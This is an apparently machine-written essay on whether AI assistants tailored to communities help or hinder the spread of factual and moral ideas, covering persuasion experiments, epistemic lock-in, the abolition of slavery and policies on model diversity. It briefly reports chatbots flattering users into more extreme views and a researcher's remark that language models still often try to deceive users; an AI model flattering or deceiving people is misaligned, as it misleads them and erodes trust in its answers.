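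Chatbots may also change the opinions of people who consult them only for information. *Large language models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall because their extreme positions on individual subjects cancelled out. In a randomized experiment, discussing political subjects with a model shifted voters' opinions towards the model's, even though the voters were seeking information and the model had not been instructed to persuade them.

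Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that short political conversations with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the ones that disagreed as biased. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, people likewise trust a source less the more it disagrees with them.

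Flattery can also prevent discovery directly. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and must work out what it is. Many guess "even numbers that go up by two" and test only examples such as 8, 10, 12. Each example fits, so they become more confident, but the rule is "numbers that go up". If they tried 1, 2, 3, they would learn that it also fits and that their guess is wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) predicts that chatbots that confirm a person's guess will similarly raise confidence and make discovery less likely. If a chatbot suggests only examples like 8, 10, 12, its user can't discover the mistake from them, even though every example does fit the rule.

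### Assistants that change minds or help people agree

Other experiments show that AI can get people to accept evidence they had rejected. In one, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024, about 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued with them for three rounds, responding to each person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and most of this effect remained two months later.

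GPT-4 Turbo, like the personalized AI in the simulation by O'Brien and colleagues, worked from each person's reasons without agreeing with their conclusion. A human expert could also have answered the believers' arguments, but few experts know the details of hundreds of conspiracy theories or have time to discuss them with every believer.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on small groups in Britain, also in 2024. Members wrote down their opinions on a divisive question, such as immigration. The AI drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, the members criticized it, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. A group can still agree on something false, but these people, like the Wikipedia editors, had to consider objections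 from the other side before the text was finished.

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the chatbot. People who believe in a conspiracy theory rarely look for a program to argue against it, and they can close one that does. The experiments show that an assistant can improve the flow of ideas if people keep using it, but work by Rathje and colleagues suggests that many would rather use something else.

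*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes studies in which reading a short warning beforehand gave people some protection against a model that tried to change their views. Such a warning is useful against a manipulative chatbot, but a community could give its members the same kind of warning about an outside assistant that was right.

### Forecasts of cheap isolation

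So far, few people depend on an assistant tailored to their community. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI could make it much easier for communities to cut themselves off. He assumes that AI systems do roughly what people want, that no one person or company seizes power, and that everyone gets a share of the wealth. He also assumes that governments neither force assistants to present a range of views nor allow completely closed communities. His argument combines trends that are already visible with forecasts:

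| Step in the argument | What is visible now | What Shlegeris forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The outside world becomes more frightening | Parents worry about social media and phones | AI makes culture change faster and finds ways to manipulate each person |
| Communities can keep members' attention | Churches produce their own lessons, novels and music | AI produces tutors and entertainment as good as any outside |
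| Supervision becomes easy | Parents use filters and read their children's messages | AI checks every message and steps in at the right moment |
| Isolation becomes cheap | People from closed communities often earn less | Nobody needs a job, and AI deals with outside institutions |
| Members choose to keep their beliefs | Many people value their faith or identity above open inquiry | They replace any AI that threatens those beliefs |
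| Leaders stay in place | Older generations die and younger ones change things | Medicine ends ageing, so the same leaders remain for centuries |

Shlegeris concludes, though he isn't confident, that some communities could preserve false beliefs, such as the belief that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old, for a thousand years or more. The last step would prolong isolation but isn't needed to start it.

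Some of the early steps already look plausible. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) moved models to chosen positions on the political spectrum by fine-tuning them on modest amounts of text, so even a small community could have an assistant that reflects its politics. It is less certain that a community could supervise its members, because AI assistants also help people who want to leave. A teenager with ten minutes' access to an ordinary assistant in a library can ask questions that once required a sympathetic adult. To prevent this, a community would have to control every device its members use, and many would resent it.

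The argument depends most on whether members would choose to keep their beliefs. Some of Shlegeris's acquaintances expect people to want beliefs that would survive careful reflection. He replies that they are generalizing from themselves, and that a devout person whose AI concluded that their faith was unfounded would give up the AI rather than the faith. People's preference for flattering chatbots supports his view, but the lasting change among conspiracy believers counts against it. Neither result settles the question, partly because a belief about a secret plot may be easier to give up than a religion that shapes someone's family, friendships and daily life.

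### Rival assistants and epistemic lock-in

Epistemic lock-in means that people's beliefs about what is true persist because the processes that could correct them no longer work. Gooen (2025), in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, imagines how competition between assistants might cause it. He calls the sketch speculative fiction, and all of it is forecast. It also assumes that AI broadly does what people want:

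1. By 2028, political camps use separate reasoning systems. The most accurate system is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and some of its conclusions are unpopular.
2. Tests show which system is most accurate, but few people care, and a rival teaches its users to distrust it.
3. People have their systems bet against one another. The accurate one wins money at first, until all the systems learn to agree on precise facts about the near future.
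4. The less accurate systems then develop worldviews in which the bets don't matter, or which are very hard to test.
5. Camps compete for people who haven't chosen a system, because they are cheaper to persuade than committed users.
6. Nearly everyone with much money or power ends up committed to one system and lets it make more and more decisions.

The third and fourth steps are the most original part of the argument. Feedback corrects the systems' errors wherever they can't avoid it, so everyone gets good weather forecasts and sensible advice about engines. The remaining errors are concentrated in subjects where feedback is weak. A society could therefore look well informed on every test that people can score and still be unable to correct its larger mistakes.

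The accurate answers might even make matters worse. Someone whose assistant is always right about trains and tax forms has good reason to trust it in general, but may then trust it equally on questions whose answers nobody can check. The participants who sorted blaps made a similar mistake when they took political agreement as a sign of skill at sorting shapes.

Present assistants don't yet look like the rival assistants Gooen describes. The Decoder reports that in a Washington Post test, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent. Even Gab's conservative chatbot leaned left. Companies with a billion users also have a reason to avoid offending half of them. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats noticed a left-leaning slant in popular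 models, and that more users trusted models when they took a more neutral stance.

This suggests a market for trustworthy general assistants as well as for flattering ones. Which market grows faster may depend on what people ask about. People who lose money when an answer is wrong will care about accuracy, like the participants in the partisan crowd experiments. Most people lose nothing by being wrong about immigration, and they may care more about agreeing with their friends. Gooen's final step also requires people to stop consulting other systems, but most users of smaller chatbots still use one of the big ones.

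### Whether tailored assistants raise or lower flow

A tailored assistant could bring more outside ideas into a community because its members trust it. The polarization model illustrates how much this might matter. In the earlier example, the stronger sceptic started at 20 percent and moved only to 27 percent after hearing Ian's good result. If the sceptic had heard the same result from a community assistant whose own belief was 30 percent, only 10 points from the sceptic's, the sceptic would have moved to 49 percent.

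But trust also makes a selective assistant more harmful. If it passed on only a bad run, with three successes in ten, the sceptic's belief would fall from 20 to 8 percent, while the same report from Ian would lower it only to 17 percent. The effect of a trusted assistant therefore depends on whether it reports results that its community would rather not hear.

Whether a tailored assistant helps ideas spread between communities that distrust each other depends partly on what its developers tailor. An assistant that uses a community's language and examples, and knows which sources its members respect, can describe the best evidence from elsewhere. For example, an assistant tailored to Catholics could tell a teacher that a secular university had found a better way to teach fractions, and explain how to use it in a parish school. Such an assistant would be most useful for subjects like this,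 where the community has no stake in the answer and general distrust of outsiders is the only obstacle. An assistant trained to share the community's conclusions would be less likely to report evidence against them.

Builders of tailored assistants will often face pressure to make them agree with their users. Many of these users come because they dislike what general assistants say, and they can leave if the new one says the same things. Longbeard, for example, measures success by fidelity to church teaching. The pressure may be weaker in professional communities, since engineers lose more from an assistant that flatters them than from one that finds a mistake in a bridge.

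More contact with opponents would not always help either. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* analyses a mathematical model in which people are drawn to their own party's choices and repelled by the other's. Under some conditions, people reach agreement if they see both parties' choices equally, but may polarize if they see the other party's choices more than their own party's. An assistant that constantly told its users what their opponents believed might therefore do more harm than one that described a useful idea without saying who had it first.

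For now, tailored assistants probably slightly reduce the flow of ideas between communities on the questions that divide them. They probably have little effect on other questions, because their users also consult general assistants. The loss would be much larger if people came to rely on a single assistant that agreed with them. General assistants that adapt to each user's politics are probably the bigger problem now, because far more people use them and few users know that someone with different politics may get a different answer.

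No experiment has compared communities that have their own assistants with similar communities that share one, and measured which ideas cross between them. Researchers could build on the blap experiment by having an assistant pass on the accurate political opponent's answers, and varying whether it shared the participant's politics and whether it named the source. If people then used the answers they had previously avoided, a tailored assistant would have increased the flow of ideas between communities.

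## Whether the argument holds for moral ideas

In the Montpellier game, a better remedy had a higher score. Nobody can look up a score for arranged marriage or eating animals, and disagreement over such questions is a large part of why communities want their own assistants. Separate communities may still help people find better moral ideas, meaning better norms for how to treat one another, but only if there is another way to tell which norms are better.

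### Experiments of living

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for moral experiment in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people make mistakes and that most of their truths are only half-truths. He concluded that a society should allow "different experiments of living", as long as they don't harm others, and let people find out in practice which ways of life are worth having.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He worries that one set of values could become permanent before people have found its mistakes. He therefore favours political experimentation and more cultural diversity, in passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He hopes that "morally exploratory" values will guide the future.

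Applied to communities, the argument has four premises:

1. Every community probably holds some moral errors.
2. Separate communities will try different norms.
3. Outsiders can see the results.
4. People can recognise better norms and adopt them.

If all four are true, a society of many communities should improve its morals faster than a uniform one.

### Whether every community is wrong about something

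The first premise is the easiest to defend. Communities hold incompatible norms about divorce, punishment and duties to the poor, so if these questions have right answers, many communities must have got some of them wrong. Even a wise community would probably be wrong about something. If it had a 90 percent chance of being right on each of 20 unrelated questions, its chance of being right on all of them would be 12 percent.

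People often defend this premise by pointing to norms that their ancestors held and they reject, such as the acceptance of slavery. That argument is partly circular. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on how far morality had progressed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that past values are bound to seem to have moved towards modern ones, whatever the modern ones are. But the premise requires only that confident communities contradict each other, and history does show that.

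### Whether separate communities try different norms

The second premise is more doubtful. A great many societies that developed for thousands of years with little contact kept slaves. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours that people in several civilisations questioned slavery and slaves sometimes attacked it, but that lasting moral campaigning against it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Separation didn't produce variety on this question, probably because powerful people nearly everywhere profited from slavery.

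If such movements are rare, more societies should at least give them more chances to start. If each society has a 1 percent chance per century of starting one, the chance that at least one of ten independent societies does so is about 10 percent, and for a hundred societies it is 63 percent. But societies that share a bias aren't independent. Factory farming may be a present example, since countries with very different religions and governments all practise it. Forethought estimates that factory farms slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year.

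British abolitionism owed a great deal to the Quakers, a small community with unusual norms. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, notes that MacAskill's key example of moral progress is the campaign by Quakers whom Benjamin Lay inspired. In 1776, Quakers in Philadelphia told their members to stop owning slaves, and nine of the twelve founders of the London abolition committee in 1787 were Quakers. The Quakers rejected slaveholding decades before their neighbours did, but in the 1730s they had expelled Lay for denouncing the slaveholders among them.

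Lay's example fits Mill's argument better than it fits the argument for separate communities. Mill was writing about individuals. He thought that only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice, and he feared that custom would stop those few from trying anything. A thousand people who are free to live differently can try up to a thousand ways of life, but the same people divided into ten strict communities may try only ten.

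Some religious assistants leave little room for new norms. *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, reports that Magisterium AI declines to speculate even on questions that divide the Church. Rebbe.io, a Jewish assistant, draws only on rabbinic sources and won't even recommend a kosher restaurant. R Street regards these limits as a strength, much like a profession's code of ethics. They make the assistants predictable, but an assistant that never speculates is unlikely to suggest a norm that its community hasn't considered.

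An assistant tailored to one community may suggest mainly that community's moral ideas, but a general assistant may not suggest many unusual ones either. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company that doesn't know whether its assistant is talking to someone in a library or a casino has to make it bland enough for the strictest setting.

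### What outsiders can see

Mill's experiments are useful to other people only if those people can find out what happened. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) describes how every society that had practised slavery, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, experimented with free labour after slavery ended. People disagreed about what these experiments were testing. In Jamaica, many freed people left the plantations to farm their own land, and sugar production fell sharply. Planters called this a failure, but for people who had worked in gangs under the whip, farming their own land was much of what freedom meant.

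Anderson argues that freed people's resistance to the terms of work they were offered changed how others understood freedom. An outsider who had seen only the sugar figures would have reached the same conclusion as the planters. She claims more generally that a society is more likely to correct its moral biases when everyone affected by an experiment can help design and interpret it.

Some evidence is harder to explain away. Slaveholders in the American South wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than free workers in the North. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson answers that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south asking to be enslaved. Northerners could also read what the escapees wrote about their lives.

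A closed community can hide much of this evidence. If outsiders learn about the community mainly from its assistant, they will get the account its leaders approved. An unhappy member may confide in the same assistant, but nobody outside will hear the complaint unless whoever runs the assistant passes it on.

### What changed people's minds about slavery

Anderson also proposes a replacement for the score. She holds that moral principles are rules everyone could agree to live by, so when people resist a norm they live under, that is evidence against it, much as a patient getting worse is evidence against a treatment.

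Anderson doubts that careful reasoning is enough, because powerful people easily mistake their own interests for what is right. In 1781 the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet called for an end to slavery, but so slowly that many people would have remained slaves for decades, because he feared that owners would otherwise lose their fortunes. When he argued for women's rights, he wanted them granted at once. He applied the same principle of equal rights to both groups, and Anderson attributes the different timetables to bias.

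Being devout didn't protect people from this bias either. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", had earlier captained a slave ship. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of a lecture by Anderson, says that Newton had no scruples about the trade while he worked in it, despite his faith. He looked back on it with horror only once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

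The British campaign against the slave trade let people with little or no formal power take part. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes many pamphlets, poems and sermons, petitions from local groups, and a boycott of slave-grown sugar that people from different social and religious groups joined. About 390,000 people signed petitions to Parliament in 1792, and in some towns the signers outnumbered the eligible voters many times over. Women, who couldn't vote, could join the sugar boycott. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published a bestselling autobiography in 1789.

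A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then stalled the campaign. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833, a year after soldiers put down a huge revolt by enslaved people in Jamaica. It compensated slave owners with £20 million and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved, so even at the end Parliament listened more to the owners.

This history fits Anderson's account, but it is one case, and other causes were at work. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the timing of the campaign to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Industry was also enriching people who had no money in sugar. Pamphlets and sermons contain arguments, so reasoning may have done more than Anderson allows. The evidence better supports a modest version of her claim, that arguments alone rarely defeat a norm that powerful people profit from.

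The way abolition spread abroad fits poorly with the fourth premise. According to Forethought, many countries gave up slave trading and slave owning because Britain pressured them. Britain, with the largest navy in the world, could have spread a worse norm the same way. MacAskill himself warns, in a passage Hanson quotes, that faster economic or population growth doesn't make a society morally superior.

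Resistance also can't reveal every wrong. Forethought points out that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise or strike. Future engineers might design digital minds that never complain about servitude. People do sometimes act for those who can't speak for themselves, as Parliament did when it outlawed cruelty to cattle in 1822, but this seems unreliable given how many chickens are killed.

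There are several possible substitutes for a score, and each can mislead:

| Possible sign of a better norm | Why it is useful | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People are healthier, safer and richer | Almost everyone wants these things | Communities disagree about what they should give up to get them |
| People try to join the community and few leave | Leaders can't easily fake it | Unhappy members may be unable to leave |
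| Those who live under the norm accept it | They know its effects best | They may know of no alternative, and animals can't object |
| The community grows | It is easy to count | Conquest and high birth rates can spread bad norms |
| People endorse it after long reflection | Reflection can expose mistakes | Different people may reach different conclusions |

Slavery did badly on most of these tests. Enslaved people died young, ran away and rebelled, and many outsiders who learned how they lived were appalled. The fourth premise is most plausible for norms that, like slavery, have human victims who can speak or flee. It is much less plausible for questions such as how many children people should have, where the signs are weak or conflicting.

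### Communities that keep different scores

Communities may judge even good evidence by different standards. Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), compares the search for a just society to a search for the highest peak on a rugged landscape. People search with different perspectives, which include standards of justice, a view of which features of a society matter, and a sense of which societies are similar. Since people disagree about which societies are similar, a reform that seems large to one person can seem small to another. Someone stuck on a low peak may therefore need help from a person with a different perspective.

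But people who see the landscape differently usually also disagree about how high its peaks are, so the people most likely to find something we have missed are also the least likely to agree with us that it is an improvement. Gaus calls this the fundamental diversity dilemma.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a Quaker school and a military academy both rate possible rules for disciplining pupils, and that their ratings follow bell curves with a correlation of r. If the academy rates a rule z standard deviations above average, then:

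expected rating by the Quaker school = r × z

The academy tries 100 rules and recommends its favourite, which will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average by its own standards. Here is what the Quaker school can expect from that rule:

| Correlation between the schools' ratings | Quaker school's expected rating of the academy's favourite |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 |
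| −0.3 | −0.8 |

If the Quaker school tried ten rules of its own, the best would typically score about 1.5. At a correlation of 0.6, the academy's advice is therefore no better than what the school could find by trying those ten rules. At a correlation of −0.3, the school should expect the academy's favourite rule to be worse than an average one.

The school would do much better with the academy's full records. It could then choose the best of the 100 rules by its own standards, which would typically score about 2.5, whatever the correlation. Communities with different values can still learn from each other's experience if they find out what happened under each norm, instead of only which one the others liked. An assistant could search such records well. Gaus's dilemma remains, though, because people leave out of their records whatever they think is unimportant. Jamaican planters, for example,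 kept more careful counts of sugar barrels than of families that could stay together.

Gaus concludes that people should stop trying to organise society around anyone's ideal, and should look for rules that people with many different perspectives can live under.

### If people never agree on one ethics

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, apply a similar idea to AI. They think much AI safety research depends on an unstated assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

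They would replace it because some disagreements seem to persist despite education, information and time to think. For example, people have long disagreed about whether fairness means equal shares or shares according to need, effort or rank. Leibo and colleagues borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. In this image, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise are the stitches that hold different communities together without making them alike.

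They propose four principles for AI:

- *Contextual grounding*: an assistant should know enough about its setting to behave appropriately there.
- *Community customization*: communities should help to set the norms of the assistants they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
- *Continual adaptation*: assistants should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval as norms change.
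- *Polycentric governance*: users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over what counts as appropriate.

All of this could run on one base model, with its maker responsible for basic safety.

Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism by arguing that people can rigorously study which institutions prevent destructive conflict, even if norms differ from place to place. But an institution can keep the peace by preserving an injustice. The American Constitution required the return of escaped slaves, and Congress strengthened this rule in 1850 as part of a compromise to hold the country together. The compromise delayed a civil war for about a decade. It also made escape harder, which suppressed the evidence that Anderson considers so powerful.

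Leibo and colleagues could answer that a system in which enslaved people had no say didn't really share authority. They also accept that plural societies may condemn extreme acts such as war crimes, but they treat these condemnations as useful conventions with a particular history. This makes it hard to explain why a stable society that excludes some people should start to include them, especially if the change would be disruptive.

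People who expect convergence also reply that long disagreement is weak evidence that people would disagree forever, because hardly anyone has argued about morality with good information and nothing to lose. Some disputes also turn out to be about facts. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. It also cites the World Values Survey, in which countries tend, as they grow richer, to move from traditional towards secular values and from a focus on survival towards self-expression.

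Some people hope that AI will settle the matter. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, the AI safety researcher known as davidad says that recent language models seem to have grasped what goodness is, beyond imitating human values. The other speaker objects that the models give contradictory answers depending on how people phrase the question. Davidad concedes that the models still often try to deceive users. He says that long conversations with them restored his confidence, and admits that this should make some people suspicious. If the other speaker is right, a community could get a model to endorse its norms by phrasing the question in the right way, so the model's judgment can't serve as a score.

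Forethought is also sceptical about convergence, though it takes the possibility of moral truth seriously. People agree about goods such as health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. As people become richer and more capable, they will have to decide what to use their health and wealth for, and differences in values that matter little now could lead them to very different choices. If there is a moral truth, people may also find it so strange that they refuse to act on it.

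Partial agreement may be enough for many purposes. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Both think the world is better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

### What counts as a moral discovery

What communities can discover depends on which of these views is right:

| View of morality | A moral discovery is | What other communities contribute |
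|---|---|---|
| One truth holds for everyone | A norm that is right for everyone | More attempts at finding it |
| Each person's or community's considered values set the standard | A norm they would endorse if they understood it fully | Examples that help them see what they value |
| People mainly need ways to live with disagreement | An arrangement that rivals can accept | Ways of settling conflicts |

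On the first view, moral diversity should be temporary. Communities try different norms, find the best one and adopt it, just as players of the remedy game adopted the best remedy. On the other two views, there is no reason to expect or want diversity to end, and a community can learn something important from its neighbours without becoming more like them.

The abolition of slavery counts as a discovery on all three views. Abolition may have been right for everyone. Many slaveholders professed the rule that people should treat others as they wish to be treated, which they would have found hard to reconcile with slavery if they had applied it honestly. And an arrangement that millions of people rebel against or flee is a poor way of living together. The case for moral experiment therefore doesn't depend on whether there is moral truth, although the case for eventually agreeing does.

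### Keeping errors from becoming permanent

On all of these views, people may be wrong now and need a chance to correct themselves. MacAskill worries that advanced AI could take this chance away through lock-in, because an AI system that copies itself perfectly and never ages could enforce its owner's values for as long as civilisation lasts. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), also by MacAskill, recommends that societies keep many futures possible and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time, without first choosing a final goal.

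Dividing people among communities lowers the risk that everyone gets stuck with a serious moral error, but raises the risk that some people do. Suppose any moral system has a 10 percent chance of locking in such an error. If everyone lives under one system, there is a 10 percent chance that everyone is stuck. With ten independent communities of equal size, the chance that all are stuck is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one is stuck is 65 percent. On average, a tenth of the population ends up stuck in both cases. The advantage of ten communities is that at least one almost certainly avoids being stuck and can show the others that people can live differently.

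This helps those inside only if they can learn from outsiders or leave. Shlegeris forecasts communities that use AI to isolate themselves, which could prevent both. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* notes that a state of affairs can last even when escape is possible, because people with power keep choosing it. A community could therefore keep a false belief even if no one were preventing change.

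MacAskill accepts that preventing lock-in requires some permanent rules, which he calls the lock-in paradox. For instance, he suggests international limits on any one country's population. Hanson thinks this remedy is more dangerous than the problem, because a central power strong enough to limit competition between societies could also impose its own values on them. He adds that living forever doesn't keep values fixed, since companies and nations can last for centuries and often change theirs.

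Schliesser argues that a world with real moral diversity will include closed-minded communities that don't want to explore anything. Forcing them to be open would make many people act against their conscience, which the political philosopher Chandran Kukathas considers the worst fate a person can suffer. Schliesser predicts that people will resist any movement that treats their deepest commitments as obstacles to progress. If he is right, supporters of moral experiment have to tolerate some communities that reject it.

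### Members who pay for the experiment

Players lose points when an experiment with remedies fails, but a failed experiment with norms can deprive people of their education, safety or freedom, and those harmed often never agreed to take part. In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill discussed a case of this kind, Mormon polygamy. He thought it bound women to an unequal bargain, but he opposed using force to end it, provided that the Mormons attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave freely. He said critics could send missionaries to argue against it.

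The American government didn't take his advice. It put intense pressure on the Mormon Church, whose president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, according to Forethought. Their disapproval is weak evidence that force improved the norm, because people often come to believe in rules that others have imposed on them.

The right to leave protects members, and it also makes the experiment more informative. A person has reason to leave if:

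value of life outside − value of life inside > cost of leaving

Suppose a woman rates her life in a community at 40 out of 100 and would rate life outside at 70. If losing her family, home and work by leaving would lower that second rating by 35 points, she will stay. An outsider who counted departures would wrongly conclude that the community suited her. When people would lose a lot by leaving, staying is weak evidence about a community. Departures are strong evidence in that case, as with runaway slaves, who risked so much to escape.

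A legal right to leave may not make leaving much easier. Hutterites, a Christian group in North America, own all their property in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men whom a Hutterite colony had expelled for joining another church could not claim any share of its property. They had worked there for years and left with almost nothing. Children are in an even weaker position, because they can't leave on their own and know about life elsewhere mostly from what adults have told them.

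A community's assistant could change both sides of the formula. If it made the outside world sound more dangerous than it is, members would underestimate how well they could live there. If it reported private doubts to parents or leaders, even asking about leaving would become risky. But an assistant that answered questions about jobs, housing and the law honestly and confidentially would make leaving easier. It would also give outsiders better reason to think members who stayed were content.

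## Policies that change how many AI models there are and how they connect

Whoever builds an assistant decides how honestly it describes life outside a community, and which base model it runs on. Governments can influence these decisions with money, purchasing rules and law. Most of the available policies act on only one or two of the quantities that affect discovery:

| Policy | What it mainly changes |
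|---|---|
| Measuring how similar models are | Nothing directly, but it shows how many distinct models there are |
| Public funding for new models | Number of models |
| Open weights | Number of tailored assistants, and sometimes of models |
| Competition law | Number of companies that control models |
| Moving personal data between assistants | How easily people can switch |
| Answers that include other communities' best arguments | Flow between communities |
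| Political neutrality rules | How much models differ, and possibly how accurate they are |

None of these policies directly changes the size of communities. But if a government funded a model that drew people away from shared assistants, those people might learn from a smaller group.

### From disclosure to subsidies

Hodel and West, who found that several models resisted collapse better than one, propose policies in three stages, starting with the easiest:

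1. Developers disclose more about their systems' goals, outputs, training data and methods.
2. Regulators monitor how similar models are across the whole market, as an early warning of problems that tests of single models could miss.
3. Governments subsidise systems that differ from mainstream ones, and possibly limit the dominance of individual models.

Reliance on a few similar AI models has been compared to banking, where large banks that behaved alike helped cause the crisis of 2007–2008. The United States has a policy of preserving minority-owned banks, and it exempts credit unions from federal income tax. These policies are useful precedents for protecting variety without the government running an industry. However, small AI models may give worse answers than large ones, whereas a dollar from a credit union is worth the same as a dollar from a large bank.

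Disclosure is easy, and the most useful thing to disclose may be the name of the base model. A Catholic who checks Magisterium AI's answer against Gemini's may not know that both can come from the same model. American purchasing guidance comes close to requiring this disclosure. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) suggests that agencies ask vendors who didn't develop a model how they have changed it, for example through system prompts, fine-tuning or filters, but the answers go to the agency rather than the public.

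### Measuring similarity

A published index of similarity would need a baseline, because two good models often agree even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose that two unrelated models each answer 70 percent of questions correctly. The chance that both are right or both are wrong is:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.49 + 0.09 = 58%

Now suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95 percent of the easy ones and 45 percent of the hard ones right. Each model still averages 70 percent, but they now agree 70.5 percent of the time. A regulator who used the simple formula would find about 12 points of excess similarity between two independent models.

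Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found a similar problem in the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used as evidence of shared mistakes. After they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But this correction can also hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, mistakes that all the models shared looked like the result of hard questions. The similarity appeared only as they added other companies' models. An index that used this correction could therefore show no monoculture even if every model on the market were alike.

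Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried a different measure. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and tested how well pairs of answers compressed together, as a zip program would compress them. Texts that share patterns take up less space together:

distance = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

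C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of the two answers, and C(xy) is their compressed size when joined. If the answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately, the distance is 0.7 when they compress to 750 bytes together and 0.4 when they compress to 600.

Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that came from the answers' length and mix of characters. On all ten sets of test questions, models that were further apart chose the same wrong answer less often. The average correlation between distance and shared wrong answers was only −0.22 after they accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Still, teams of five models chosen using the measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable teams. The method needs only the models' answers, so a university could use it without any company's permission.

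Similarity can also occur at one level and not another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that AI coding assistants seem to make the style and details of programs more alike but leave programmers' overall approaches varied. An index based on the text of programs would exaggerate the loss of variety. Whoever publishes an index should therefore also publish the models' answers, so that others can test it under different assumptions. Companies might also try to manipulate the index by changing their models' style, which is much easier than changing the models' ideas.

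### Paying for models that markets neglect

Public money also funds AI models outside Chile and Switzerland. OpenEuroLLM, a three-year project that began in 2025, has about €37 million to build open models for the European Union's official languages. In the same year, America's National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to open models for science. Together, the two budgets are less than half of what Epoch AI estimated Grok 4 cost to train.

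Acemoglu's argument that markets neglect alternatives supports funding new models, but only if they are real alternatives. Hodel and West would subsidise specialised systems that use less common training data, serve minority communities and give different answers from mainstream models.

A government could also pay to record speakers of a small language or scan its archives, without funding a model. This would probably cost less than training a competitive model, and every developer could use the data. It would help preserve and spread ideas, but it wouldn't add an independent model.

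The R Street Institute wants as many different models as possible but warns governments against choosing national champions, because it doesn't want one company or state to define AI's morals. Switzerland's Apertus model is open, which partly addresses this concern.

### Open weights, competition and switching

A model has open weights if its developer publishes its parameters, so that anyone can run and adapt it. Open weights make it cheap to tailor assistants to communities. They also protect communities if the developer later withdraws the model, because it can't take back downloaded copies. But many assistants adapted from one open model may still share its assumptions. If the developer also publishes the training data and code, other people can change them and train a different model.

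American purchasing rules now distinguish between these kinds of openness. An AI contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys much of what the federal government uses, took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that a model is "fully open" only if its architecture, parameters, code and training data are all public. Contractors don't have to pass on the clause's rules about foreign control to suppliers of such models. This exception doesn't cover models for which only the weights are public, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Apertus would probably qualify as fully open, but Latam-GPT, which is based on Meta's Llama, probably would not.

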